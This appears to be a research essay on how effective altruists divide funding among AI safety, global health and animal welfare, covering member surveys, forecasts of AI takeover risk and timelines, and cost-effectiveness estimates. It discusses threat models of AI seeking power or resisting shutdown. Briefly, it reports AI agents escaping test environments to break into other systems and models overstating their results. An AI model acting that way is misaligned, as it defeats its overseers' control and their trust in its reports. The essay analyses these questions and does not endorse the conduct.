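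On average, the leaders gave AI 26.8%, global health 15.7%, farmed animals 14.7%, community building 10.2% and biosecurity 8.2%. For every dollar to global health, they would give AI $1.71, while members in the smaller survey would give it 78 cents. The difference is mostly due to members giving global health a larger share, since the two groups' shares for AI are less than four percentage points apart.

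The leaders' answers varied widely around these averages. One would have given AI about 5%, and another about 45%. The range for global health was nearly as wide. On a broader question, longtermist causes got 45.2%, slightly less than near-term work for animals (23.8%) and people (22.6%) combined.

AI's share had hardly changed in the five years since a similar survey in 2019, even though ChatGPT came out during that time. Global health's share had risen from about 11% to 16%, and that of farmed animals from under 10% to 15%. Leaders were also less keen to promote AI safety above the movement's other ideas than leaders had been in 2023. Agreement fell by more than one point on a seven-point scale, and slightly more leaders now disagreed than agreed. The guest list had changed since 2023, so individual leaders may not have changed their minds.

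The survey's twenty-five respondents are too few to settle much. The organisers had picked guests partly for their knowledge of branding and fundraising, and gave them half an hour to answer a long list of difficult questions. Two respondents wrote afterwards that they had felt rushed. Grayden added that people who promote global health had historically not been invited to such meetings. If so, a low figure for global health is partly a result of who was invited.

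### Jobs

Among respondents to the 2024 survey who did effective altruist work, 42% said their work involved AI risks and 19% said it involved global health.

| Cause | Number who chose it | Share of people | Share of all choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risks | 266 | 42% | 27% |
| Building the movement | 198 | 31% | 20% |
| Global health | 119 | 19% | 12% |
| Animal welfare | 115 | 18% | 12% |
| Biosecurity | 87 | 14% | 9% |
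| Other causes | 74 | 12% | 8% |
| Other existential risks | 72 | 11% | 7% |
| Comparing causes | 49 | 8% | 5% |

The shares of people add up to 155% because respondents could choose several causes, and about 630 people made 980 choices. Someone who writes policy papers on AI and engineered viruses counts under both AI risks and biosecurity, and someone who runs a student group might choose four or five causes. So 42% is the share of workers who spend any time on AI. AI's share of the whole group's working time must be lower, and 27% is a reasonable guess if people divide their time evenly among the causes they choose.

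However one counts, AI has more than twice as many of these workers as global health, even though global health received twice as much money in 2025. These facts are compatible because most of a bednet grant pays for nets and for the people who hand them out, few of whom would see a survey of effective altruists. AI grants mostly pay researchers and policy specialists, who often would see one.

The survey also misses many health jobs, because a member who joins a health ministry or a large aid agency may not describe the job as effective altruist work. One commenter made this point about earlier results, and added that 80,000 Hours had strongly encouraged careers in AI safety and filled its job board with AI jobs. The commenter was impressed that so many members still put global health first.

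### What members want and what causes receive

In January 2026 a fundraiser for farmed animal charities compared the surveys with actual spending. Members and leaders wanted roughly 18% to 24% of resources to go to animals, but animals were getting about 7%. Among the reasons the fundraiser suggested were that donors outside the movement are easier to interest in poor people than in chickens, and that leaders who say AI is somewhat more urgent may leave listeners thinking nothing else matters. Coefficient Giving did not seem to be the cause, since it gave farmed animals 9% of its money, more than the average.

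One reader replied that AI had also received less than the surveys favoured, so enthusiasm for AI could hardly explain the shortfall for animals. Another noted that, in the fundraiser's figures, only global health received more than the average share that survey respondents gave it. It received more than double that share, and this excess needed explaining.

GiveWell's ordinary donors, very few of whom probably took part in the surveys, explain most of it. The table below uses Moore's count for 2025, which is fuller than the fundraiser's data. The last column leaves those donors out.

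| Cause | Members wanted | Leaders wanted | Received in 2025 | Received, without GiveWell's ordinary donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | 30% | 16% | 50% | 34% |
| AI | 23% | 27% | 25% | 33% |
| Farmed animals | 19% | 15% | 10% (all animals) | 13% (all animals) |
| Other catastrophic risks | 16% | 8% (biosecurity only) | 5% | 7% |

Without those donors, global health gets only slightly more than members wanted, AI gets about ten points more, and animals still get less. The largest proportional shortfall is for existential risks other than AI, which get less than half of what members would give them. No one in the exchange commented on that category.

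The reply about AI is also out of date. By 2025 AI received about a quarter of all the money, close to what both groups had asked for, and its share will probably be well above that in 2026. Members may want more for AI now than they did in the winter of 2023–24, since its rating has risen. The leaders had a five-year average in mind, which one unusual year would not change much. But showing that AI is still underfunded would take newer surveys.

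In the 2020 survey, the last to ask members where they gave their own money, 62% had given to global health, 27% to animals and 18% to AI and other long-term causes. Yet almost as many people named AI as their top cause as named global poverty. A member who cited these figures in the discussion *Is EA half AI* guessed that someone who worries about AI may not know where to send $500, while someone who worries about malaria can use GiveWell's list.

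### Conferences, the forum and student groups

Counts of event topics are older and rougher than the surveys. In 2022 a member sorted the topics at that year's EA Global conferences and the smaller, locally organised EAGx events. *A count of topics at EAG and EAGx's from this year* reported about three times as many on AI and longtermism as on everything else. Someone replied with a list of sessions that don't clearly belong on either side, including one on climate philanthropy, one by Our World in Data on presenting complex data, and a meeting for members in Africa. Since the count combined AI with every other long-term cause, it doesn't show AI's own share.

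A better figure comes from the organisers of a conference in Boston, who estimated that about 10% of attendees would focus on global health and planned to give it about 15% of the programme. This was reported in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* by a member who could only really help people in global health and had asked before applying whether enough of them would be there. The member reckoned that 10% meant 100 to 150 people and was satisfied, but would have started to hesitate at half that number.

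A conference programme also depends on what its organisers believe. A former head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs EA Global, wrote that when the centre has to divide content between causes, it tries to reflect the range of expert opinion. The best guess at the time was that 70–80% of this opinion favoured longtermist work or work on existential risk. A programme built this way reflects the organisers' view of expert opinion and is weak evidence of what members would have chosen.

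The most recent evidence is limited. More than 400 people attended the closing session of EA Global London 2025, on effective altruism's relationship to AI safety, and some had to stand, according to *A reflection on EA Global London 2025*. That shows interest in the subject, though a closing session can draw a large audience on almost any topic. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) counted 2,943 people at its EA Global events in 2025, up from 2,294 the year before, but did not break the figures down by cause.

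AI has become the most common subject on the EA Forum. An early count, *EA Forum's interest in cause areas over time*, found about as many posts on AI as on animal welfare or other catastrophic risks, and about half as many on global development. Posts about the movement itself outnumbered all of these. AI safety became the most common subject in March 2023 and mostly remained so for the rest of that year. Global health still accounts for only about one post in twenty.

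Andreu, a newcomer who had trained as a cosmologist, was surprised by how much of the forum's front page was about AI. At least six of the eleven threads were on the subject, while the movement's introduction listed ten areas of interest. Andreu had left a workshop with the impression that leaders were using the fashion for AI to draw people towards more pressing problems. Another member replied that most leaders really do think AI is the most important cause, and have for a long time. The member also thought AI took up so much of the forum partly because it is more fun to argue about online than poverty. Eleven threads on one day are a tiny sample, but newcomers see the front page first, and readers who want other topics have to know that they can filter it.

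In the smaller survey, 57% of respondents thought they would probably have become involved even if the movement had done little about the causes they then cared about most, but almost a third thought they probably would not have. If they are right, a front page or conference that seems to be all about AI could turn away a good number of people who would have come for global health.

There are no comparable figures for student groups. The centre reported that one of its support programmes had about 275 highly engaged group members in 2025, up from about 200, and that a university pilot had 84, up from 36, but it did not publish their views on causes. The leaders in Santa Cruz mostly agreed that the top 20 universities should have separate groups for effective altruism and AI safety, and few disagreed. If that happens, the effective altruism groups may end up with fewer AI enthusiasts even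 as more students work on AI.

### Who answers the surveys

There is no list of effective altruists from which to draw a random sample. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics*, which analysed an earlier survey, compared the answers of people who had reached it through different websites and organisations, and of people who were more and less willing to respond. These comparisons can show whether one mailing list has skewed the results, but not what people who never saw the survey think. Rethink Priorities suspects that less engaged members are less likely to answer. Since those members favour global health, a complete count would probably lower AI's rating.

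Counting GiveWell's donors would lower AI's standing further. If just 1% of its 150,000 or more donors had filled in the 2024 survey, they would have added about 1,500 people to its 2,078 respondents, and AI would almost certainly not have tied with global health. But a survey of effective altruists is right to leave out donors who have no interest in the movement.

The wording of a question can matter as much as the sample. A separate survey of effective altruists and alignment researchers concluded that the effective altruists were lukewarm about longtermist causes (*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*). The conclusion rested mainly on responses to two statements: that the movement's shift towards these causes had been good, and that they should be its primary focus. A member who wants AI to get 30% of the money, more than any other cause, could easily reject the second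 statement. The survey also asked how "promising" each cause was, but a critic pointed out that people may call a young field promising because it has room to grow, whether or not they think it should come first.

The results are also biased in the other direction, because the survey invites only people who identify with the movement or take part in it. This can leave out people who work on AI safety without calling themselves effective altruists, even though their grants may come from Coefficient Giving and count as effective altruist money. Of all the statements about AI, leaders agreed most strongly that the field should include many more people from outside effective altruism. If that happens, a future survey could find support for AI safety work falling among members in a year when the movement's funders spend more on it than ever.

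## How likely a takeover is, and how soon

Much of the disagreement over AI's share of the budget comes from different estimates of how likely a takeover is and how soon AI could attempt one. Published estimates of the danger run from about one in four to one in 200,000, but they don't all cover the same event. Some cover only human extinction, while others include a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive. Still others count any AI disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, even if people caused it on purpose.

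### The estimates donors began with

The best-known estimate is Toby Ord's, published in 2020, of a 1 in 10 chance over the next hundred years. Ord warned that this showed only the right order of magnitude and could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range of about 3% to 30%. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, the researcher MichaelA found even that surprisingly precise for such a subject. It is also unclear whether Ord's figure includes deliberate misuse of AI. His chapter is mainly about an AI system that seizes control, but it also mentions misuse and gives no separate figure for it. If the 1 in 10 includes misuse, Ord's estimate for a takeover alone is lower.

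James Fodor challenged Ord's figures in *Critical Review of The Precipice*. Rose Hadshar, who later collected such forecasts, lists Fodor's estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2120 as 0.0005%, or one in 200,000.

Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, broke the question into steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He put the chance that people will be able to build the dangerous kind of system by 2070, and afford it, at 65%. The other steps each assume that the earlier ones have happened:

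- People have strong incentives to build and use such systems (80%).
- Systems that don't seek power are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
- Some systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion (65%).

Multiplying the four probabilities gives about 14%. Carlsmith then asked whether the systems would permanently disempower all of humanity, and whether that would be an existential catastrophe. Those two steps brought the total down to 5%, and by May 2022 he had raised his estimate above 10%. The result is sensitive to each guess. Changing the third step from 40% to 80% would have doubled the original 5%.

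Carlsmith's report did not cover how to lower the risk or how such work compares with other causes, so a donor could not work out from it how much to spend. Funders still used numbers like his. Hadshar's list gives the FTX Future Fund's estimate as 5.8% by 2070, and the fund offered prizes for arguments that would change its mind.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament to test whether people who disagreed about such risks could persuade one another. Some of the 169 participants were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or other dangers, and the rest were "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent record of predicting events a short time ahead. They revised their forecasts in teams over four stages and wrote out their reasons, with prizes for the best explanations. Because forecasts for dates as distant as 2100 can't be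 checked for decades, participants also predicted one another's forecasts for those dates and earned points for accuracy.

The table gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI specialists.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
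| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not much change either side's views. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their beliefs, since no one could embarrass them over a forecast for 2100. The strongest believers in AI risk made unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

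Superforecasters and AI specialists expected powerful AI at different times, but this explains only part of the gap between their estimates of extinction risk. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters raised their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that human-level AI would arrive by 2070. Under the same assumption, AI specialists raised theirs from 2% to 6%, which was still six times the superforecasters' estimate.

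Some of the short-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions and shows that both groups underestimated AI. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across four AI questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

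That weakens the case for trusting the superforecasters' low numbers on AI, but it doesn't show that the specialists' higher numbers are right. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and the most accurate participants were no more or less worried about the long run than the others.

### What experts expected in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's answers from May and June. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert sees a 2% chance that it will cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert puts that chance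 at 10%.

In 2022, the tournament's AI specialists put the chance of the same kind of disaster at 12%, without assuming rapid progress. The panel has different members, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone has become less worried, but it also doesn't support the idea that experts' fear has risen in step with AI's abilities.

The panel thinks smaller disasters are more likely. The median expert gives a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Some panellists think such an event would lead governments to act before anything much larger happened.

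### How soon

Ord (March 2026) argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody should plan around a single date, because well-informed people disagree too much and most are very unsure themselves.

| Forecaster | What AI would be able to do | Even odds by | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Match top experts at virtually all mental tasks | 2030 | 2027 to after 2050 |
| Toby Ord | Take over the world if its aims were wrong, and double the pace of scientific progress | 2038 | 2029 to 2126 |
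| Median expert on the panel | Beat a highly skilled professional at almost all desk work, at up to five times the cost | late 2050s | no figure |

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If they do, there is a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 and a 75% chance that it happens by 2065. After allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. Because the forecast is about what panellists will agree on, a shift in opinion could change the answer as much as a new machine could.

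Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is known for expecting powerful AI early, but he leaves a 10% chance that it is more than 25 years away. His group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its dates slightly earlier. The economist Ege Erdil is known for expecting powerful AI late. Ord cites Erdil's median of 2045 for automating all remote work, but Erdil gave 2040 for full automation in a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026. Ord still thought in July that transformative AI was probably a decade away, he said in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026).

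These dates affect which causes donors choose as well as which AI grants they make. If powerful AI is thirty years away, a donor can buy bednets now and pay for AI safety later, when researchers know more about the systems they need to control. If it is three years away, later grants will come too late to help. Ord puts the chance that powerful AI arrives within five years at about one in five, which is high enough to make waiting dangerous but leaves plenty of time in most cases.

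Ord therefore wants AI funders to support slow projects too, such as new research fields, doctorates and books. A project that takes five years to produce results has a one-in-five chance of coming too late, so it keeps about 80% of its expected value. He suspects that people who work on AI risk already give too much weight to early dates. One reader disagreed, and put the chance of fully automated AI research within five years at 50%. They thought money spent preparing for early dates achieves more because fewer people are working on the problem now, and most of the work would still be useful if AI took longer.

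### How to read the evidence of 2026

Evidence in 2026 supported people who expect powerful AI soon. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) reviewed the evidence up to July for 80,000 Hours. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI models complete at least half the time, based on how long the tasks take a person. That length doubled every seven months until the middle of 2024 and has doubled every four months since. The best models could often do work that takes a person 12 to 24 hours.

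The expert panel's forecasts lagged behind AI progress. In the spring, the panel expected that by the end of the year the best model would complete tasks that take people 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that had already reached just over three hours.

Progress in other fields was just as fast. Earlier in the year an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, which Wiblin counts among the main evidence from 2026. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, though no defenders were working against them.

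AI did much worse on open-ended research. Epoch AI reported in October that it had asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%, and both overstated their results. Wiblin had found a similar weakness in messy work such as running a shop. He attributes AI's success in software largely to quick, automatic feedback, which lets companies train a model on whatever works. Even in software, by METR's rule of thumb, a model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length fails about a third of those tasks on every attempt.

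The weak results matter because many forecasts of very early dates assume that AI will soon take over AI research. Writing code is only one part of that job. Still, the sceptical evidence is mostly about what current models can't do, and such limits have often been short-lived.

There is much less evidence about what AI systems would do with their abilities. In 2026, AI agents left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, which is a real sign that agents may ignore limits people set for them. But an agent that breaks rules to finish a task may not try to hold on to power afterwards, so the incidents are stronger evidence for the risk of serious accidents than for the risk of a takeover.

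### The sceptics' case

Sceptics distrust the highest estimates because of who makes them. In a February 2026 survey, 59 people at a summit for leaders in the field gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People who think the risk is tiny rarely make a career of it, and would be unlikely to attend. Believers can reply that specialists in any danger have chosen their subject, and that the institute's broader panel puts the chance of a disaster causing mass death at 10% if progress is rapid. This reply is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but not to adopt the summit's 25%.

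Sceptics also point out that estimates of extinction risk can't be checked against past frequencies. Weather forecasters learn what 10% means by seeing rain on one in ten such days, but people forecasting human extinction get no such feedback. Small changes to a question can also change the answers enormously. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public for the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, the median answer was 5%. When they asked for odds instead and gave examples of very rare events, the median was one in 30 million.

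The reply is that the same problem undermines confident low estimates, and that a funder can't avoid the question by refusing to name a number, because any division of the budget implies one. Both points are fair, but they support a wide range of estimates, not a particular figure such as 10%.

The most substantial objection is that powerful AI need not seek control. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) distinguishes the claim that some capable systems would seek power from the claim that they would permanently disempower humanity, and a sceptic can reject either. Hadshar collected tournament teams' reasons for doubt. Teams argued that AI systems would have no ill will and might look for resources in space, and that people would defend themselves, refuse to hand over critical systems, and use AI to make other AI safer. They also argued that killing everyone would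 be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down.

Other participants answered that an AI system could resist being switched off, or use up resources people need, without malice. Companies and governments might hand over control because machines do the work much more efficiently. People would also have to stop every attempt by a hostile system, because a single success might be enough.

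The point about remote places is a good reason to doubt extinction but a weak reason to doubt a takeover, because a ruler doesn't have to kill everyone. The tournament counted an outcome as extinction only if fewer than 5,000 people survived, which excludes a takeover that left a billion alive. Its extinction figures are therefore too low to use as estimates of how likely a takeover is. Its figures for mass death could be too high or too low for that purpose, because they include deaths from misuse of AI but leave out takeovers that kill few people.

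### What a lower estimate does to the budget

Effective altruists' rough formula for comparing causes implies that the right AI budget is proportional to the probability of a takeover. Each extra dollar achieves less as spending grows, so if a takeover were a tenth as likely, AI would stop being the better use of money at a tenth of the spending.

A donor might put the chance of a takeover at 10% and approve of the likely split for 2026, about $1.5 billion for AI out of $4.1 billion. The table shows how that donor should split the money, by the same reasoning, at lower probabilities and if money reduces the risk ten times as effectively as the donor thought.

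| Chance of takeover | AI budget on the donor's assumptions | AI budget if money works ten times as well |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.5 billion (37%) | all $4.1 billion |
| 1% | $150 million (4%) | $1.5 billion (37%) |
| 0.1% | $15 million (0.4%) | $150 million (4%) |

The calculation assumes that other causes can absorb the rest of the money without achieving less per dollar. If they can't, AI's share would fall a little less steeply.

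On the donor's assumptions, lowering the estimated chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 1% makes AI a minor cause in the budget instead of one of the two largest. But someone who puts the chance at 1% would choose the same budget as the original donor if they thought the grants were sufficiently more effective.

A donor who can't decide between estimates should also be wary of using only the one that seems most likely. If she gives 80% weight to a 0.1% chance and 20% to a 10% chance, the average is about 2.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the less likely estimate. On the original donor's assumptions, that average would justify spending about $310 million on AI, about 20 times as much as the 0.1% estimate alone would.

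The tournament's superforecasters reached a similar position. They put the chance of extinction by AI at well under 1%, but when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among threats to humanity's survival, they gave AI the largest share. After the tournament, they were asked to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world where no one was yet spending on these threats, and they gave more to nuclear war than to AI. They did not have to choose between AI and malaria in either exercise.

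## What another dollar buys in each cause

A high chance of an AI takeover is a reason to give to AI safety only if the gift lowers that chance. AI safety has no count of results comparable to those in global health and animal welfare. GiveWell can estimate how many children's lives a donation for malaria medicine saves, though the estimate relies on some guesses. Animal charities can count the hens that have left cages, but find it harder to tell how many would have left anyway.

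### From a trial result to a life saved

In parts of Africa where most malaria comes in a few months of the year, health workers go from door to door giving young children a course of medicine each month of the season. Delivering a course costs about $1.37. GiveWell (2024) used a $6.4 million grant for Nigeria to show why saving a life nevertheless costs about $3,000:

1. The $3,000 pays for 2,189 monthly courses.
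2. At an average of 4.4 courses per season, that protects 498 children.
3. Without the medicine, malaria would kill 4.1 children a year among these 498 and the older children around them, who also benefit when fewer people carry the disease.
4. About 70% of those deaths, or 2.9, would happen during the season.
5. The medicine prevents 46% of the 2.9, or 1.3 deaths.
6. Other funders respond by moving some of their own money elsewhere, which reduces the gain to one life.

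The fifth step uses the trial results. GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) starts from a pooled analysis in which the medicine cut malaria cases by 75%. Small adjustments raise this to 79% for a treated child, and GiveWell assumes that deaths fall in proportion to cases. The 46% figure is presumably lower because it also covers older children who get no medicine.

GiveWell scores each grant as a multiple of a benchmark, roughly the good done by giving cash to very poor people. Its best guess for the medicine in Burkina Faso is 18 times that benchmark. Staff also gave a range for each input to the estimate, and they think each range has a 50% chance of containing the true value.

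| Input | Best guess | Range | Score across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in malaria deaths among treated children | 79% | 67–85% | 15–19 |
| Untreated children who die of malaria each year | 0.67% | 0.31–0.95% | 8–25 |
| Benefit lost because other funders move their money | 43% | 23–64% | 11–24 |

The trial result is the most certain of the three, although cases fell by much less, only 25% to 55%, in one large study of real programmes. The death rate is much less certain, because countries with a lot of malaria keep poor records of why people die. GiveWell also assumes that malaria contributes to 0.75 deaths from other causes for every death it causes directly, so about 43% of the deaths in the calculation are indirect. When GiveWell published the report, it had not systematically checked whether other funders fill the gaps it leaves. It calls its cost-effectiveness numbers "extremely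 rough".

GiveWell (2021, updated November 2025) estimates that, averaged over its grants from 2022 to 2024, saving a life cost $3,500 with vitamin A, $4,000 with malaria medicine, $4,500 with payments that encourage parents to vaccinate their babies, and $5,500 with bednets. These averages do not show what the next dollar will do. In GiveWell's made-up example, a charity spends its first $1 million on nets where malaria is worst and saves 200 lives at $5,000 each. It spends the next $2 million in places with less malaria and saves 250 lives at $8,000 each. The average is about $6,700 per life, but a donor who gives after the first $1 million pays $8,000.

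The same thing is happening to GiveWell as its budget grows. In 2026 GiveWell lowered the minimum score for a grant from 8 to 6, which it expected to allow about $90 million of grants that it might not otherwise have made. Its benchmark produces about 0.003 units of value per dollar, and in its 2024 report it gave 116 units to preventing the death of a child under five. A grant that only just qualifies therefore does as much good, counting all its benefits, as saving a young child for

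116 ÷ (6 × 0.003) ≈ $6,400

GiveWell's old minimum score of 8 is equivalent to about $4,800 per child. In July, Coefficient Giving halved its own minimum for health grants, to a level it equates with a score of about 4.5, or $8,600 per child. Most of GiveWell's grants score above its minimum, but the minimum is the best guide to what extra money buys.

The higher cost per life makes it slightly easier for AI safety grants to match bednets. At $5,000 per life, $1 billion of AI grants had to cut the chance of a fatal takeover by 0.0025 percentage points to do as much good. At $6,400, the required cut is about 0.002 percentage points, or one in 50,000.

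### Hens out of cages

Cage-free campaigners have to win a company's promise and then make sure the company keeps it. The Humane League, an American charity that runs such campaigns, estimates that each dollar it spent on them between 2015 and 2024 spared about two hens from cages. Its formula is

hens spared per dollar = hens covered by promises × share of promises kept × charity's share of the credit ÷ cost

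Other estimates are much higher. Animal Charity Evaluators' *The Humane League* estimates that the charity's work on enforcing promises affects about 11 hens per dollar. Rethink Priorities' *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar* covers campaigns by all charities up to 2018, including those for chickens raised for meat.

Much of the gap comes from how each group accounts for time. The Humane League counts a hen once, when she is spared, and assumes that she would have had almost no chance of leaving the cage without campaigners. Rethink Priorities assumes that a kept promise makes a difference for between 4 and 36 years, and counts those years. That guess alone creates a ninefold range in its estimate. Outsiders can check The Humane League's formula, but they can't verify its figure because the group hasn't published the underlying data, which it fears people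 would misread.

The campaigns do have visible results. Rethink Priorities expected companies to keep 48% to 84% of their cage-free promises if nobody spent much on enforcement. According to the *Humane League Annual Report 2025*, companies had kept 92% of the promises due by 2024. Enforcement helped, but the earlier estimate left out its cost.

The next dollar given to hen campaigns will probably do less than the average one. The campaigns may be a very good use of money and still have little room for a billion dollars. More than 40% of all cage-free promises were due in 2025, and when Animal Charity Evaluators reviewed The Humane League that year, most of the companies concerned were not reporting progress. The evaluator thought the charity could make good use of $28.7 million a year, only a little more than the $24.4 million it received in 2024.

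### What AI safety funders can count

AI safety funders can count the researchers they train, the papers those researchers publish, the laws that pass and the practices companies adopt. When Coefficient Giving announced its expansion in September 2026, it mostly described money committed, faster decisions and the plans of organisations it supports. It treats the growth in grants as a rough sign that its staff are finding more good projects, but says moving money is not the goal.

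GiveWell would call most of these things outputs, like the number of children who get medicine, rather than outcomes, like the number who survive. Comparing its malaria calculation with a hypothetical one for a new AI safety method shows where evidence is lacking.

| Malaria medicine | A new AI safety method | Evidence for the AI figure |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a course | Cost of the research | Accounts |
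| Children reached | AI companies that use the method | Company statements and outside inspection |
| Deaths without the medicine | Chance of a takeover without the method | Judgement |
| Fall in deaths in trials | Fall in the chance of a takeover | Tests on current models, then judgement |
| What other funders would have done | What the companies would have done anyway | Judgement |

Suppose $1 billion has a 10% chance of producing a method that would remove 2% of the takeover risk. Companies have a 50% chance of adopting it, and there is a 20% chance that nobody else would have developed it in time. The expected effect is

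10% × 2% × 50% × 20% = 0.02%

of the risk, or one part in 5,000. If the chance of a fatal takeover is 10%, that comes to 0.002 percentage points, exactly enough to match GiveWell's minimum. The inputs are invented, but each looks modest, which helps explain why supporters find the case so easy to believe. If all four are twice too high, the grants achieve a sixteenth as much. If all four are twice too low, they achieve sixteen times as much. No existing evidence could rule out errors of that size.

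Published estimates disagree just as much. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package, most of it for pandemics, would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.00025 percentage points per $1 billion on their cautious assumption, and by 0.00125 on the one they think more realistic. The effective altruist who imagined a Manhattan Project for AI safety assumed about 0.038 points per $1 billion, some 150 times the lowest figure. The 0.002 points per $1 billion that AI grants need falls between these estimates, all of which are based on assumed effects.

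Donors cannot measure such a small change in risk, but they could check some of the steps that would lead to it. GiveWell has begun reviewing grants two or three years after making them to see whether its predictions held. Before making a grant, an AI safety funder could likewise write down which companies it expects to be using the method, by what date, and what they would probably do without it. It could then pay outsiders to check those predictions.

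Such checks would show failure more easily than success. If companies used none of the research that the $1 billion funded, or had been about to do the same work themselves, the research grants would almost certainly have missed the target. If companies adopted a method because of the grants, and it made current models behave better in outside tests, a donor should become more confident. But the donor would still have to guess whether the method would work on a system capable of taking over.

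### Is AI safety still neglected?

Effective altruists may give about $1.5 billion to work on AI risk in 2026, at least 300 times what Scott Alexander thought the world was spending on it in 2015. By a rough formula they use, another dollar would then do at most 1/300 as much good as it did in 2015, other things being equal.

The danger cannot have grown enough to make up the difference. Someone who already put the chance of a takeover at 10% in 2015 could raise that estimate at most tenfold, to 100%. The remaining thirtyfold improvement would have to come from better projects, which is possible but a lot to assume.

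AI companies also spend money on making their systems safe, which lowers the value of donations for the same work. If they spent as much as donors do on the same things, the next donated dollar would be worth half as much under the formula. This reduction doesn't apply to work the companies would rather not pay for.

Another dollar for AI safety is still the best use of a donor's money if it does more good than anything else they could fund today, even if it does less than it would have in 2015. If the first dollars each did a thousand times as much good as a dollar spent on bednets, the next one could do a three-hundredth as much as they did and still do more good than bednets.

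Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that staff time is the main limit on its own impact. It expects to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones, so that its staff can concentrate on the most important.

This is a good defence of the grants it has made, but not of spending another dollar. A field with ideas and money but too few people needs people more than it needs more money. In July, the organisation explained in relation to its health work that programmes delivering medicine or nets can grow more easily than advocacy or scientific research. AI safety consists almost entirely of research, policy work and training. GiveWell also needs skilled staff, and has expanded its research team from 38 to 85 in two years, but each of those researchers can direct millions of dollars to nets and medicine.

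Higher pay can attract more researchers, but recruiting them this way can be expensive. If a research group that pays 50 people $200,000 each raises everyone's salary to $260,000 to recruit five more, its wage bill rises from $10 million to $14.3 million. Each extra researcher then costs $860,000, more than four times the old salary. Computing power is easier to buy in large amounts, but it is useful only if there are researchers with experiments worth running.

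Coefficient Giving's staff shortage also creates an opportunity for other donors. If it turns down good proposals because nobody has time to investigate them, a donor who can judge projects independently may find excellent ones that need money. Giving the same dollar to Coefficient Giving would add to a budget that its staff already struggle to spend well.

The returns to AI safety funding have probably fallen a lot since 2015, but nobody has shown that they are now lower than the returns to health funding. GiveWell publishes its minimum score, which falls as money arrives. Coefficient Giving also has a minimum standard for AI grants, but it did not give a number when it announced the expansion. Donors would learn more about what the next dollar buys from descriptions of a few grants that barely passed or failed than from the total Coefficient Giving has committed.

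### Putting three causes in one unit

Comparing the causes directly requires a common unit. Rethink Priorities has built a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model that lets users change the assumptions. A much simpler version, using years of healthy human life, is enough to show how much the answers can change.

| Cause | Pessimistic assumptions | Healthy years per dollar | Optimistic assumptions | Healthy years per dollar |
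|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria medicine | $7,000 saves a child who lives 60 more years | 0.009 | $2,000 saves the same child | 0.03 |
| Hen campaigns | 9 chicken-years improved per dollar, each worth 1/10,000 of a human year | 0.0009 | 120 chicken-years, each worth 1/100 of a human year | 1.2 |
| AI safety | $1 billion cuts the risk by 0.0001 percentage points | 0.0003 | $1 billion cuts it by 0.1 points | 0.3 |

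The malaria medicine costs are the low and high ends of GiveWell's range across different places, and the chicken-years are the low and high ends of Rethink Priorities' range. The values for a chicken-year and the cuts in AI risk are illustrative. The AI figures assume that each of eight billion people would lose 40 years of life.

Health ranks first of the three under the pessimistic assumptions and last under the optimistic ones. Its estimate changes by a factor of only 3.5 between the two, compared with about 1,000 for AI and 1,300 for hens. A more elaborate model could show a full range of possibilities instead of two extremes, but evidence about what AI grants achieve and how much a hen's suffering matters would still be missing.

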